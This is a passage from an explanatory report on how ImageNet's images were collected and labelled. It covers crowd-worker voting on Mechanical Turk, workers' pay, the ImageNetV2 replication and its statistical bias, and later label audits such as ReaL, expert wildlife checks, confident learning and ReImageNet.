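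Ramaswamy's team trained one simple classifier on ImageNet pictures of these objects and another on a mixture of ImageNet and GeoDE pictures, keeping the total number the same. They also tested CLIP, the OpenAI model on which OpenCLIP is based. The table gives accuracy on GeoDE by region:

| Region | ImageNet pictures only | ImageNet and GeoDE pictures | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
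| West Asia | 69.4% | 88.2% | 84.0% |
| Americas | 68.6% | 89.1% | 84.4% |
| South-East Asia | 67.3% | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 86.4% | 79.9% |
| Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% | 78.7% |

Adding GeoDE pictures cut the gap between Europe and Africa from 7.2 points to 3.3. Part of the overall gain must come from training and testing on pictures collected in the same way, so the team also tested both classifiers on 13 kinds of object from Dollar Street. There, the mixture raised average accuracy from 60% to 69%.

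GeoDE is now less useful for finding weaknesses in the largest models. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports GeoDE error rates of 6.0%, 4.9% and 4.8% for models trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion examples. These are averages, so error rates could still differ between regions.

A dataset balanced across regions can still be unbalanced across the countries within them. *GeoDiv* (2026) counted GeoDE's pictures of ten kinds of object and found 1,661 from Japan but 432 from China. It found none from India or the United States, because GeoDE's six regions leave out South Asia and its "Americas" region covers only Central and South America.

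The main drawback is cost. Each GeoDE picture cost $1.08, or about $67,000 for the whole set, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, ImageNet-1k's training images would have cost about $1.4 million and full ImageNet about $15 million. Many of ImageNet's categories would also be hard to fill this way. Ramaswamy's team dropped wild animals such as gnus and camels from its list because they don't live in all six regions.

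## How crowd workers decided which images stayed

The searches returned an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per category, but most did not belong in the category. The ImageNet team posted the sorting work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers earned money for each task the client approved.

### One category at a time

Each task covered a single category. Deng and colleagues gave the worker the category's definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and asked the worker to click on the images that contained the object. An image counted even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered, because the team wanted variety. A photograph of a strawberry next to an apple therefore passed as "strawberry", and the worker had no way to record the apple.

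Checking a label is much easier than supplying one. Few people would come up with the word "whippet", but many can compare a photograph with a definition and a Wikipedia page. However, workers never saw the alternative labels. Someone checking pictures for "laptop" had no reason to consider whether "notebook" fitted better, so the same picture could be accepted under both.

In *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Li (2010) showed how the team improved the task. The basic screen had the instruction "Click on the good images". The team added the links, and then a quiz on the definition, because some workers didn't read or understand it. One WordNet sense of "box" is the area on a ball field where the batter stands, and one sense of "keyboard" is a holder with hooks for keys. A worker who looked only at the word would click on cardboard boxes and computer keyboards. The team also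 began asking workers whether a category could be pictured.

### From votes to a decision

Even workers who follow the instructions disagree. In an example from Deng and colleagues, six workers judged whether three pictures showed a Burmese cat. All six accepted one picture, four accepted another, and three accepted the last.

The team therefore kept an image only if a convincing majority of several workers accepted it. Since some categories need more votes than others, the team measured the difference. For each category, they drew a random sample of candidates and had at least ten workers vote on each. From these votes they worked out a confidence score for each combination of yes and no votes, meaning the probability that an image with those votes is a good one. They then collected votes on each remaining candidate until its score reached a set threshold. The scores for two categories were:

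| Yes votes | No votes | Confidence for "cat" | Confidence for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.95, a value chosen here for illustration. A "cat" picture passes after two yes votes, with a score of 0.97. If the second worker votes no instead, the score drops to 0.46, and a yes from a third raises it only to 0.85, so more votes are needed. A "Burmese cat" picture scores 0.83 after two yes votes and 0.90 after three, still too low. If each further yes vote raised the odds as much as the third did, the score would reach about 0.94 after four and 0.97 after five. That fits the team's remark that "Burmese cat" might need five workers.

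The scores also depend on how many of the candidates are good. According to Li's talk, workers had accepted 59% of the candidates for "domestic cat" but only 4% of those for "walrus". Out of 100 candidates for "domestic cat", a worker who judges 90% of pictures correctly, whatever they show, would accept about 53 of the 59 good ones and 4 of the 41 bad ones, so a yes would be right 93% of the time. For "walrus", the same worker would accept about 4 good pictures and 10 bad ones, so a yes would be right only 27% of the time. A fixed rule such as "two yes votes" would therefore have let far more errors into some categories than others.

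Deng and colleagues don't mention experts at this stage, so they presumably counted an image in the sample as good if most of its ten or more voters accepted it. If so, a score of 0.97 means that a larger group of crowd workers would very probably agree with the first two, not that an expert such as a cat breeder would.

In some categories, no image received a majority of votes. The team took this as a sign that the category was hard to illustrate. A shortage of suitable candidate images could also have caused it, but the team thought this was rare because it had searched so widely.

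### The 99.7% check

To test the result, the team drew 80 categories from all depths of the mammal and vehicle branches and asked a separate group to check every image in them. Precision, the share of a category's images that show the object, averaged 99.7%. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test images from the yearly challenge themselves and found five errors, so 99.7% were again correct. With so few errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.8%.

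Deng and colleagues tested the effect of the cleaning with a simple recognition program that compares a new picture with the most similar ones in the collection. On 16 kinds of mammal, the program did better with the cleaned images than with the raw search results.

But the 99.7% figure is probably too high for ImageNet-1k, at least if "correct" means matching WordNet's definition. Kisel and colleagues found that all or nearly all of the validation images for "canoe", "black-footed ferret" and "sunglass" show something else, such as kayaks instead of canoes. Those three categories account for about 150 of the 50,000 validation images, or 0.3%, which equals the entire error rate implied by the 99.7% figure. The organisers randomly split one pool of images into the validation and test sets, so the test set should have the same faults. The checkers may have accepted kayaks as canoes, as the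 workers had.

The larger check also covered only two branches of WordNet, both made up of animals and solid objects. Categories in other branches, such as geological formations, may be easier to confuse. Precision doesn't measure how many good pictures the workers threw away, so a category could lose half of its good candidates and still have a precision of 100%.

Neither check counted objects that the label leaves out, such as the apple beside the strawberry. Asking about each of the 1,000 categories for each of the 1.43 million images in ImageNet-1k would have taken 1.43 billion questions. The organisers did label every target object for the 2013 detection task, which had only 200 categories. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, put even that at 80 million answers for 400,000 images. To reduce the work, the organisers began with broad questions such as "Is there an animal?" If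 the answer was no, they didn't need to ask about cats or horses.

### When workers agree on the wrong answer

Voting removes errors only if different workers make different ones. Suppose a category has 9,000 candidate images that don't belong in it, and each worker accepts 5% of them. If workers make mistakes independently, two workers will both accept about 23 of these images, and three will all accept about one. If the workers share a misconception and all accept the same 450, extra votes remove none of them.

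Yang and colleagues found such a case in the category "ancient", which WordNet defines as a person who lived in ancient times. The search engines returned mostly ancient artefacts, and workers who hadn't read the definition agreed that these were ancient. The definition quiz was meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but evidently didn't always do so.

Yang's team also suspects that workers have a "positive bias", a tendency to say yes when asked whether a picture contains a certain thing. A picture with only weak evidence for the category can then collect enough votes to stay. The team cites earlier research on image searches, which found that people are also more likely to say yes when a picture fits a stereotype. ImageNet's task may have offset some of this, because doing nothing counted as a no vote. Later researchers tested how the form of the question changes the answers.

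Unfamiliar words are another source of shared error. Yang's team asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily words brought an image to mind. "Peasant" scored 3.36, while "cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70. The researchers expect workers to misclassify pictures more often when they don't know the term. The same must be true of many of ImageNet's animal names. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) used experts instead of an anonymous crowd to study wildlife in ImageNet-1k, and later efforts to correct the labels have used trained annotators working with models.

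Voting affects which pictures remain even when the workers are right. Yang and colleagues observe in their post on the ImageNet site that workers reached consensus only on the most distinctive images of a category. A picture of a cat half hidden behind a curtain belongs in the cat category, but it will get mixed votes and may never reach the threshold. The pictures that remained were therefore probably easier to recognise than a random sample of correct ones.

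### Fifty thousand workers

By 2010, Li's team had hired more than 25,000 workers. Li (2013) gives a total of over 50,000, and Li and Deng give 49,000 from 167 countries. Li and Deng date this work to 2007–2010, but according to Li's 2010 slides, the team discovered crowdsourcing in the summer of 2008. A 2008 start fits the collection's growth better, since the same slides show zero images in July 2008, 3 million that December and 11 million in April 2010.

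When planning the project, Li assumed that two to five people would vote on each image, and used three in her calculation. For 160 million candidate images, that would come to 480 million votes, or about 9,600 per worker. (In a talk transcribed by Digitalcast, Li says there were nearly a billion candidates, but 160 million is the team's own later figure and fits the size of the finished dataset.) Crawford and Paglen, in *Excavating AI*, a critical essay on training images, put the average speed at 50 images a minute. If that is the speed of a single worker, the average worker spent a little over three hours on ImageNet, and the whole workforce about 160,000 hours. Some workers must have done far more than the average and others only a few tasks.

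Deng and colleagues' account of the labelling doesn't give the workers' rate of pay. Slides from 2008 by Alexander Sorokin and David Forsyth, which appear in a Georgia Tech lecture, show a payment of one cent for answering "Is this a dog?" about one picture. At that rate, 480 million votes would have cost $4.8 million. ImageNet's workers saw many pictures per task, so the team probably paid less for each. A worker labelling 50 images a minute would have needed about a quarter of a cent per image to earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

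Deng's team doesn't report the workers' ages, education or languages either. Language matters because the definitions were in English and the workers came from 167 countries. For that reason, *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) used only workers from the United States when it repeated the labelling of ImageNet images on Mechanical Turk. The 13,536 tasks cost $1.50 each, or $20,304 in total, plus a 20% fee to Amazon.

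### Pay, credit and the alternatives

Li raised the labour question in 2010, on a slide that read "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" She followed it with charts of Mechanical Turk workers in general, by Panos Ipeirotis of New York University, one of which marked a typical Stanford graduate student's income. On another slide, she noted that the team had hired its 25,000 workers during the recession of 2008–2009. Her answer seems to have been that many workers were not poor and that the jobs came at a good time. Neither point shows whether ImageNet paid fairly for an hour's work.

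Workers' own accounts are less favourable. Krista Pawloski began working on Mechanical Turk in 2008, while on maternity leave, and later relied on it full time. In an article for the magazine In These Times on the closure of the marketplace, she recalls clients who paid far below the minimum wage and could refuse to pay for finished work without consequences. She cites a 2016 Pew study in which more than half of the workers earned less than $7.25 an hour. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes mass rejections of completed work and account suspensions by faulty algorithms. Kauffman, who was too ill to work outside her home, disputes the argument by the platform's supporters that workers chose to accept the pay, saying she had no meaningful choice.

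Neither woman writes about ImageNet's tasks, so their accounts are evidence about the marketplace, not about Li's team. But the power to refuse payment could also affect the labels. If a client rejects work that disagrees with the majority, a worker who recognizes a kayak has a reason to click on "canoe" if she expects most others to do so.

ImageNet has also been criticised over how it credited its labellers. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* counts their labelling as "ghost work", a term that the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri coined for paid human labour hidden behind automated systems. *Discipline and Label* (2024) builds on earlier critical histories of ImageNet, which examined how certain kinds of data work became invisible. On this view, the workers helped to write the dataset, because their judgement decided which images a model would learn to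 label "stove" or "canoe". On the last slides of their talk, Li and Deng thank 34 people by name, followed by "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers". Listing 49,000 names may have been impractical, but the lack of information about the workers also limits research, because nobody can tell from the published labels whether workers in India and the United States voted differently on stoves.

The usual defence of using crowd workers is that no other method was affordable. Li calculated that labelling 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each, at three votes per image and two images a second, would take one person 600 million seconds, or 19 years of working day and night. At 2,000 hours a year, it would take 83 years. The team had first tried undergraduates, and then considered having programs do part of the sorting. They rejected this because a dataset made by machines could only be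 as good as the best algorithms of the time, and they wanted a dataset that would help improve on those algorithms. Experts would have been too expensive. *Bugs in the Data* reports a target rate of about $50 an hour for its experts, and at that rate 160,000 hours would cost $8 million.

The reply makes a convincing case for needing a crowd, but a less convincing one for low pay. By the estimate above, paying every worker the federal minimum wage would have cost about $1.2 million, which is a large sum for a university project but not an impossible one for a dataset of this size.

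Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, so a similar project today would have to use another marketplace. Its votes might also not come from humans. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI for their tasks. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), users can look up their transaction history until January 28, 2027. After that, workers will lose access to any records the platform still holds of what they earned on ImageNet.

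## Repeating the collection to test the method

For most of a decade, researchers scored their models on the same 50,000 validation images and kept whatever changes raised the score. Reusing a test set this way can raise scores by luck. Suppose someone trains 1,000 variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and reports only the best score on the 50,000 images. If the variants make independent errors, that score will be about 0.6 percentage points too high. Thousands of people repeating this for years could inflate scores much further.

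A group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a new test set using ImageNet's method to check whether models' original scores were sound. If they were, the models should do about as well on the new pictures.

### Copying the search and the voting

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, recreated the validation set because most papers report scores on it. The original validation images came almost entirely from Flickr, whereas the training images came from several search engines. The team searched Flickr for each category's WordNet synonyms, starting with photographs from the year after the July 2012 release of ImageNet-1k, since ImageNet might already have used up the best of the earlier ones. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might depend on a model trained on ImageNet. The searches produced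 208,145 candidate images.

Mechanical Turk workers then sorted the candidates in grids of 48, in a task modelled on the original, with at least ten workers judging each image. Recht and colleagues call the share of workers who accept an image for a category its selection frequency. If eight out of ten workers accept an image as a goldfish, its selection frequency is 0.8.

The ImageNet team had set a different voting threshold for each category but had not published the thresholds, and nobody could bring back the same workers from 2010. Recht's team therefore mixed old validation images into the grids to see how often the new workers accepted them. The average acceptance rate was 0.71, but it varied widely between categories. Images of African elephants had rates between 0.8 and 1, while images for "nail", meaning the fastener, had much lower rates because many workers thought of fingernails.

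For each category, the team sorted the old images into five bands by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish images fell between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that band. The researchers then checked every image themselves and replaced the wrong ones before running any models. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 0.73.

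### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Recht and colleagues tested more than 60 models, and top-1 accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. The order of the models hardly changed:

| Model | Old validation set | ImageNetV2 | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
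| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, about the level of the winning entries of 2013 and 2014. The researchers equate the drop with losing five years of progress.

They split the fall into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which tuning models on the old images inflated their scores. The distribution gap arises if the new images differ in kind from the old ones, for example by being harder. Sampling error comes from which 10,000 images the team happened to draw. It is at most about one point, so the first two parts must account for nearly all of the fall in accuracy.

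Comparing many models helps separate those two causes, which a single model's scores can't do. Later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, although they had benefited from more years of tuning on the old images and should have lost more if tuning were the cause. A model's accuracy on the new set was about 1.11 times its accuracy on the old set, minus 20.2 points, so a model that was 10 points better on the old set was about 11 points better on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that tuning was an unlikely cause. They could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same number of points, but that would not affect the ranking.

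The team made two more test sets from the same candidates to see how much the choice of images mattered. One used only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other used the ten most frequently selected images in each category.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
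| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most selected per category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets came from Flickr, and the researchers had checked all three by hand. Yet average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and the hardest, as wide as the range across the neural networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and similar models. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how strictly the researchers used workers' votes to filter the images.

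It was still unclear why models did far worse on the matched set than on the old images. The two sets had almost the same selection frequency, so they should have been about equally difficult.

### Why matching on a few votes picks harder images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the fall in accuracy to the small number of votes per image. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how often workers would accept an image. By chance, some doubtful images get eight votes and some clear ones get only eight. Most of the old images were clear, because they had already passed ImageNet's filter. Most of the new candidates had come straight from a search, so a new image with eight votes was more likely to be doubtful than an old one with the same score.

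As a made-up example of the effect, suppose that ten workers vote on each image, and that they accept clear images 90% of the time and doubtful ones 60% of the time.

| Out of 1,000 images | Old validation set | New candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 800 | 200 |
| Doubtful images | 200 | 800 |
| Clear images with exactly 8 votes | 155 | 39 |
| Doubtful images with exactly 8 votes | 24 | 97 |

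Among images with eight votes, 155 of the 179 old ones are clear, but only 39 of the 136 new ones are. Replacing an old eight-vote image with a new one therefore usually swaps a clear image for a doubtful one. If the researchers match the two sets at every number of votes, 54% of the new set will be clear images, compared with 80% of the old set, even though the vote counts match. A model that recognises 90% of clear images and 50% of doubtful ones would score 82% on the old set and 72% on the new one, without any overfitting.

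More votes reduce the problem but don't remove it. In a simplified model from Engstrom's team, the matched set is a mixture of images like the old ones and images like the unfiltered candidates. With n workers per image, the share of images like the old ones is n/(n + α + β), where α and β describe how the candidates' selection frequencies are spread. In the team's illustration, α and β are both 2, so the share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty.

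The team had 40 workers judge each image in ImageNetV2 and in a sample of the old validation set. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder after all. Both figures are higher than in the Berkeley study, probably because Engstrom's team used only workers with a good record. This difference between the studies can't explain the result, because the bias also appears in the Berkeley group's data. When Engstrom's team repeated the matching with five of the original votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14.

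Adjusting for the new selection frequencies cut the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model of the remaining noise cut it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points, about 31% of the original fall. The correction also weakened one of Recht's arguments by removing the extra gain for better models. Each point of progress on the old set now corresponded to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, which still gives no sign that later models had gained less on new images than on old ones.

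### What workers choose when they see several labels

Selection frequency has another weakness. Workers who judge one label at a time may accept several labels for the same object, and more votes can't fix this.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) tested ImageNet's labelling method on 10,000 validation images, ten from each category. The researchers combined each image's ImageNet label with the top five predictions from each of ten models, which gave about 14 possible labels per image. Workers first judged each label separately, as in the original task. For nearly 40% of the images, they accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's. Even when an image showed only one object, they often accepted as many as ten labels.

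The researchers then showed a second group of workers the most widely accepted labels for each image, usually fewer than five, all at once. These workers chose one label for each object and identified the main object. They settled on far fewer labels, so much of the earlier confusion came from the form of the question, not just from the workers' lack of expertise. Their label for the main object matched the ImageNet label for only about 80% of the images, even though the ImageNet label was among the options.

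Part of the mismatch came from images with several objects. More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from at least two ImageNet categories. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object that differed from the ImageNet label. For example, images labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show the wearer in a military uniform that is more prominent than the helmet. Models still tended to predict "pickelhaube", presumably because they had learned which of the two objects is usually the ImageNet label.

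Tsipras and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy was about 10 points lower on images with several objects, but the difference almost disappeared when they counted the name of any object in the image as correct. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) likewise found that models score higher on ImageNetV2 images with only one valid label.

Neither workers nor models could reliably tell some pairs of categories apart. No model did much better than chance on these pairs. Tsipras's team suspects that the searches had mixed up the images and that the workers could not sort them out. The task sometimes made sorting harder. For example, the Wikipedia links for "laptop" and "notebook" overlapped.

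Workers in the study accepted the best models' answers almost as often as the ImageNet labels. Ordinary crowd workers could therefore no longer tell whether a model with a higher score recognised images better or fitted patterns particular to ImageNet more closely.

### Trained people take the test

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment, lasting more than a year, in which five members of the research team labelled images by choosing among all 1,000 categories. (The lead researcher, Vaishaal Shankar, is not the Shankar of the 2017 study of where ImageNet's pictures come from.) The five practised on validation images that were not in the test, wrote a guide to 431 categories, and could look at 100 training images per category while they worked. Each labelled 1,000 images from the original validation set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2,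 shuffled together.

The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched any valid label for the image. To decide which labels were valid, they reviewed models' answers by hand, and later the five people's answers too.

| Participant | Old validation set | ImageNetV2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | −0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | −0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | +0.5 |
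| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | −0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | −8.5 |
| Best model tested | 95.5% | 89.6% | −5.9 |

The people's scores on the two sets differed by no more than a point, while all the models did worse on the new set. Three of the five people had helped to review the test images earlier, and waited six months before their training to reduce the chance of remembering them. The other two, D and E, had never seen the images, and both beat the best model.

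People and models made mistakes on different kinds of images. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On the 590 categories of objects, all five people were more accurate than the best model on both sets.

These results also cast doubt on the claim that models passed human accuracy in 2015. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, still gives the error of a trained human as about 5% and describes ResNet, with 3.57%, as the first model to beat it. The human figure is a top-5 error and comes from one person, who labelled 1,500 images for Russakovsky and colleagues. Shankar and colleagues point out that a model can be correct on this measure without being able to tell similar categories apart. ImageNet-1k has five categories of turtle, for example, and a model can name all five. By their own measure, their five participants were 3% to 9%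 more accurate than the models of early 2015.

The best models have since passed 97% on the old images under the same kind of scoring, about the level of Person E, according to *When does dough become a bagel?*, a 2022 analysis of the remaining errors. Nearly half of the models' supposed mistakes turned out to be valid answers, but human reviewers found about 40% obviously wrong.

### The part of the fall still in dispute

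The human results are compatible with Engstrom's explanation, because an image that makes untrained workers hesitate and that a model misclassifies can still be easy for someone who has studied the categories. But the results also show that the new images are not inherently harder to identify, so the models' lower scores reflect a real weakness.

Engstrom and colleagues suggest two reasons why even 3.6 points may overstate the unexplained part. First, some workers accept more images than others regardless of what the images show, which adds noise that the correction does not account for. Second, both the original workers and those in the later studies had accepted the old images, while only the later workers had accepted the new ones.

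Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, read the fall in accuracy as evidence that models overfit their training data. Recht's team tested a different claim, about tuning on the test images. Models may well have learned patterns that work better on ImageNet's pictures than on others, but the fall alone can't prove it, because differences in image difficulty account for most of it.

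In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues estimated that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels are wrong, which could in principle lower a good model's score by about four points. However, the estimate assumes that when two strong models agree on an answer, they are as reliable on the new images as on the old ones. If models are worse on the new images, the method will count some of their errors as wrong labels. Wrong labels also can't explain the whole drop in scores, because the models still lost 5 to 8 points when Shankar's team judged their answers by hand.

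## Correcting the labels of the 1,000-class set

Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet-1k by collecting new images, while other researchers checked the labels of the existing 50,000 validation images. The ImageNet team's own checks had found about 0.3% of images mislabelled, but estimates from later audits ranged from about 5% to 20%. Much of this variation comes from how auditors defined a wrong label. If a photograph of a strawberry and a lemon is labelled "strawberry", one auditor may accept the label because it names something in the picture, and another may reject it because it leaves out the lemon.

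### Labels proposed by models

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had models suggest labels and paid people to judge them. Nobody can keep 1,000 categories in mind, so the raters needed a short list for each image. The researchers tested 19 models on 256 images that five computer vision experts had labelled, looking for a smaller group that rarely missed a valid label. They chose six models, whose suggestions averaged 7.4 labels per image and included 97.1% of the experts' labels.

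All the models agreed with the original label for 25,111 images, so the team kept those labels without further checks. Five raters judged each of the other 24,889 images. They saw up to eight labels at once and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each. To combine their answers, the team used a statistical method that estimates each rater's error rate. The resulting set, called ReaL (short for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the other 3,163 images because they had no labels left.

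ReaL accuracy counts a model's top prediction as correct if it matches any of the image's accepted labels. The original ImageNet labels score 90.0% by this measure, and the two best models of the time scored just over 90.5%. If the dropped images count as errors too, about 16% of the original labels are wrong.

Beyer and colleagues also found that gains in accuracy on the original labels had become a weaker guide to gains in ReaL accuracy. Each extra point of original accuracy came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. The category "desktop computer" helps explain the drop. More than three-quarters of its images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that picked one of the valid objects at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. The best models matched it 71% of the time because,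 as with the pickelhaube, they had learned which object is usually the label.

Skipping images for which the models' predictions all matched the original label leaves any shared errors uncorrected. The team also gave the original label an extra vote on animals because they believed it indirectly reflected expert websites.

### Experts on wild animals

*Bugs in the Data* casts doubt on that belief. Sasha Luccioni and David Rolnick recruited 20 wildlife experts, who checked all 13,450 validation images in the 269 categories of wild animals and found 12.3% of the labels wrong. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in 16 categories at least half the images were mislabelled.

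| Category | Wrong images |
|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% |
| Rock crab | 96% |
| Tailed frog | 96% |
| Kit fox | 92% |
| Goldfinch | 90% |
| Centipede | 60% |
| Crane (the bird) | 22% |

Many of the images labelled "centipede" show millipedes or furry caterpillars, and the mislabelled "cranes" are herons and egrets. Luccioni and Rolnick think the main cause is inexperience, among both photographers and crowd workers. A photographer who mistook an egret for a crane wrote the wrong caption, the search engine returned the picture for "crane", and crowd workers who knew no more about birds accepted it. Rare animals have a further problem because a common lookalike will turn up far more often in a search.

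The experts also recorded faults that do not make a label wrong. People appear in 6.7% of the images, 4.5% show other kinds of animal, and 1.4% show a toy or another imitation. The choice of species is also skewed. Of the 25 bird categories that name a single species, 60% are for species found in the United States, which has 8.4% of the world's bird species.

### Confident learning

Experts and raters are expensive, so it helps to know which images to show them. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) use a model's predicted probabilities to find labels that may be wrong. They assume that the chance of a labelling mistake depends on the true category and not on the particular image. A leopard, for example, is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub".

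Let pⱼ(x) be the probability that the model gives to category j for image x. The model must not have trained on x, since it could have memorised the label. The method has five steps:

1. For each category j, set a threshold tⱼ equal to the average of pⱼ(x) over all images labelled j.
2. For each image labelled i, find the categories whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable one. Add 1 to the count Cᵢⱼ, where j is the chosen category. If no category reaches its threshold, leave the image out.
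3. Scale the counts for each label i so that they add up to the number of images with that label.
4. Add up the scaled counts where i and j differ, and divide by the number of images n. The result, ρ, is the estimated share of wrong labels.
5. For each image, subtract the highest probability of any other category from the probability of its label. Flag the ρn images with the lowest results.

Suppose a dataset has 100 images labelled "fox" and 100 labelled "dog", with thresholds of 0.6 for fox and 0.8 for dog. An image labelled "fox" gets a probability of 0.10 for fox and 0.85 for dog. Only dog reaches its threshold, so the image counts as a dog with the wrong label. The full counts might look like this:

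| Label | Counted as fox | Counted as dog | Left out | Scaled: fox | Scaled: dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 60 | 15 | 25 | 80 | 20 |
| Dog | 4 | 76 | 20 | 5 | 95 |

The estimate is 20 + 5 = 25 wrong labels out of 200, or 12.5%, so the method flags the 25 images with the lowest results in step 5. The example image scores 0.10 − 0.85 = −0.75 and would almost certainly be among them. Each class has its own threshold so that the method doesn't count too many images as dogs when the model is overconfident about dogs. Such a model also gives high dog probabilities to real dogs, which raises the threshold for "dog".

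In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied the method to ten datasets. It flagged 5,440 images in ImageNet's validation set, using probabilities from a ResNet-50. For each image, five Mechanical Turk workers then chose the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it alone. By that rule, 2,916 labels were wrong, or 5.8% of the validation set. A majority of workers chose the model's label for 1,428 of these images, both labels for 597 and neither for 293. The other 598 had no majority.

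The 5.8% is a lower bound because nobody had checked the images the method did not flag. The researchers therefore reviewed 1,934 images themselves, taking 67 seconds on each, compared with about five for the workers. They found faults in 16% of the unflagged images and estimated that close to 20% of all labels were faulty.

That 20% includes many labels that name something in the picture. For 9.1 of the 16 percentage points, the reviewers thought both the original label and the model's suggestion applied. If such labels count as correct, the error rate estimated from the same figures falls to about 9% to 11%.

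Confident learning probably missed so many errors because its model had trained on ImageNet's labels. If the training images for "black-footed ferret" include pet ferrets, the model will give that label a high probability for a picture of a pet ferret, and the method won't flag the error. The method also flagged some correct labels, such as one on a close-up of part of a sewing machine. The workers could choose only between the existing label and the model's suggestion, so for a picture of a camel spider labelled "tick", they accepted "scorpion", which is also wrong.

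### How ReImageNet's annotators worked

Volkov and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague relabelled the entire validation set from scratch and published the result, ReImageNet, in August 2026. Their annotators drew a box around each object that belonged to one of the 1,000 categories and named its category, so an image can have any number of labels.

The team trained seven people aged 16 to 50, including geology specialists, dog enthusiasts and car enthusiasts. They practised on categories chosen for their difficulty, such as reflex cameras, which are easy to confuse with other cameras. Later, the team sometimes gave several annotators the same images without telling them, to check whether their answers matched.

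The team sorted the categories into 97 groups by their parents in WordNet, with a median size of seven categories, then rearranged many by hand because WordNet had grouped unlike things together. The definitions that annotators wrote from the pictures could differ sharply from WordNet's. For example, "ear, spike" means a spike of grain in WordNet, but most of the pictures in that category show maize.

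The labelling screen offered suggestions from two models. One proposed up to five boxes, and the other, OpenCLIP, listed its 20 most likely categories with example pictures. Annotators could accept, change or ignore these suggestions. They could also mark an object as "not sure" or record that the image showed none of the 1,000 categories. For animals, they consulted iNaturalist, a website where experts verify photographs of species.

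Annotators kept finding cases that the rules did not cover, although the researchers had expected to settle the rules before labelling began. At first, annotators were supposed to label every object they could find, including a tiny minivan and its wheel in a picture of a balloon. The number of labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so the team restricted the task to objects that people notice immediately. Annotators also asked whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The team added tags for imitations and reflections, which let users of the dataset include or exclude such objects.

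The annotators are now going through the images again with the final rules. This time their suggestions come from multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. The team expects only minor changes.

### Where the 12% comes from

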